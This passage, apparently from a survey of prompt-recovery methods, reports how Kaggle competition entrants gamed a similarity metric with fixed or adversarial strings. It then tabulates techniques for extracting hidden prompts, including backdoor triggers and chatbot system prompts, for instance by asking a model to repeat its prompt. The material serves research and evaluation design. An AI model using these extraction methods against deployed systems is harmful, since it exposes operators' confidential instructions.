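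Cubing spreads out the high scores but does not change their order or remove the floor. Entrants found that a fixed text could score well without containing any information about the particular prompt. One entrant's *Solution Summary* describes combining the answers of four fine-tuned language models, the largest Mixtral-sized, for a score of 0.65 on the final test data. Adding the same fixed text to every answer raised the score to 0.67.

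The entrant calls this text the "0.63 prompt", which suggests it scored about 0.63 by itself. If so, four fine-tuned models did only slightly better than a text that did not depend on the question. The score is a cubed cosine similarity, so 0.63 corresponds to a similarity of 0.86, which would look like a good result in a paper.

Combining a guess with a fixed text probably helped because the embedding model averages over its input tokens. The fixed text pulls the average towards the middle of all likely prompts, so a bad guess does less damage.

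Other entrants attacked the embedding model directly. *Prompt Recovery Challenge* describes a submission that used the same string of tokens for every prompt because it produced unusually high similarity scores. A team that finished in the top 3.4% also added generic prompts to its answers, as a member explains in *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*. The team scored 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the leaders.

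The organizers could have exposed these tricks by running the recovered prompts, since a fixed string cannot make Gemma turn one text into a poem and another into a formal letter. Scoring the wording with a second embedding model would also have helped, because a string tuned to one model may not score well with another.

### Which approach suits which case

For each situation, the table lists the approach that did best in the most similar tests. Most of those tests used short prompts and models from 2024 or earlier.

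| What the searcher has | Kind of prompt | Goal | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few output texts | Short, ordinary instruction | Reuse the prompt | RPE with a capable proposing model |
| One output text, and prompts from the same source to train on | Ordinary instruction | Recover the wording | PTP |
| Output text, and no similar prompts to train on | Ordinary request | Recover the meaning | A capable chat model's guesses, tested by running them |
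| Detailed probabilities for many output tokens, and a large training set | Ordinary instruction | Recover the wording | PILS, trained on the same target model |
| Weights and output logits | Up to about seven tokens, including random strings and backdoor triggers | Exact match | SODA |
| Weights and many output texts | Short, ordinary instruction | Same behavior in any wording | GCG, started from a language model's guess |
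| Queries to a base model that has the hidden prompt in its input | Ordinary instruction | Recover the wording | Ask the model to repeat the prompt |
| Output text from a chatbot | Long system prompt | Recover the rules and details | No reliable method; direct requests recovered more than search |
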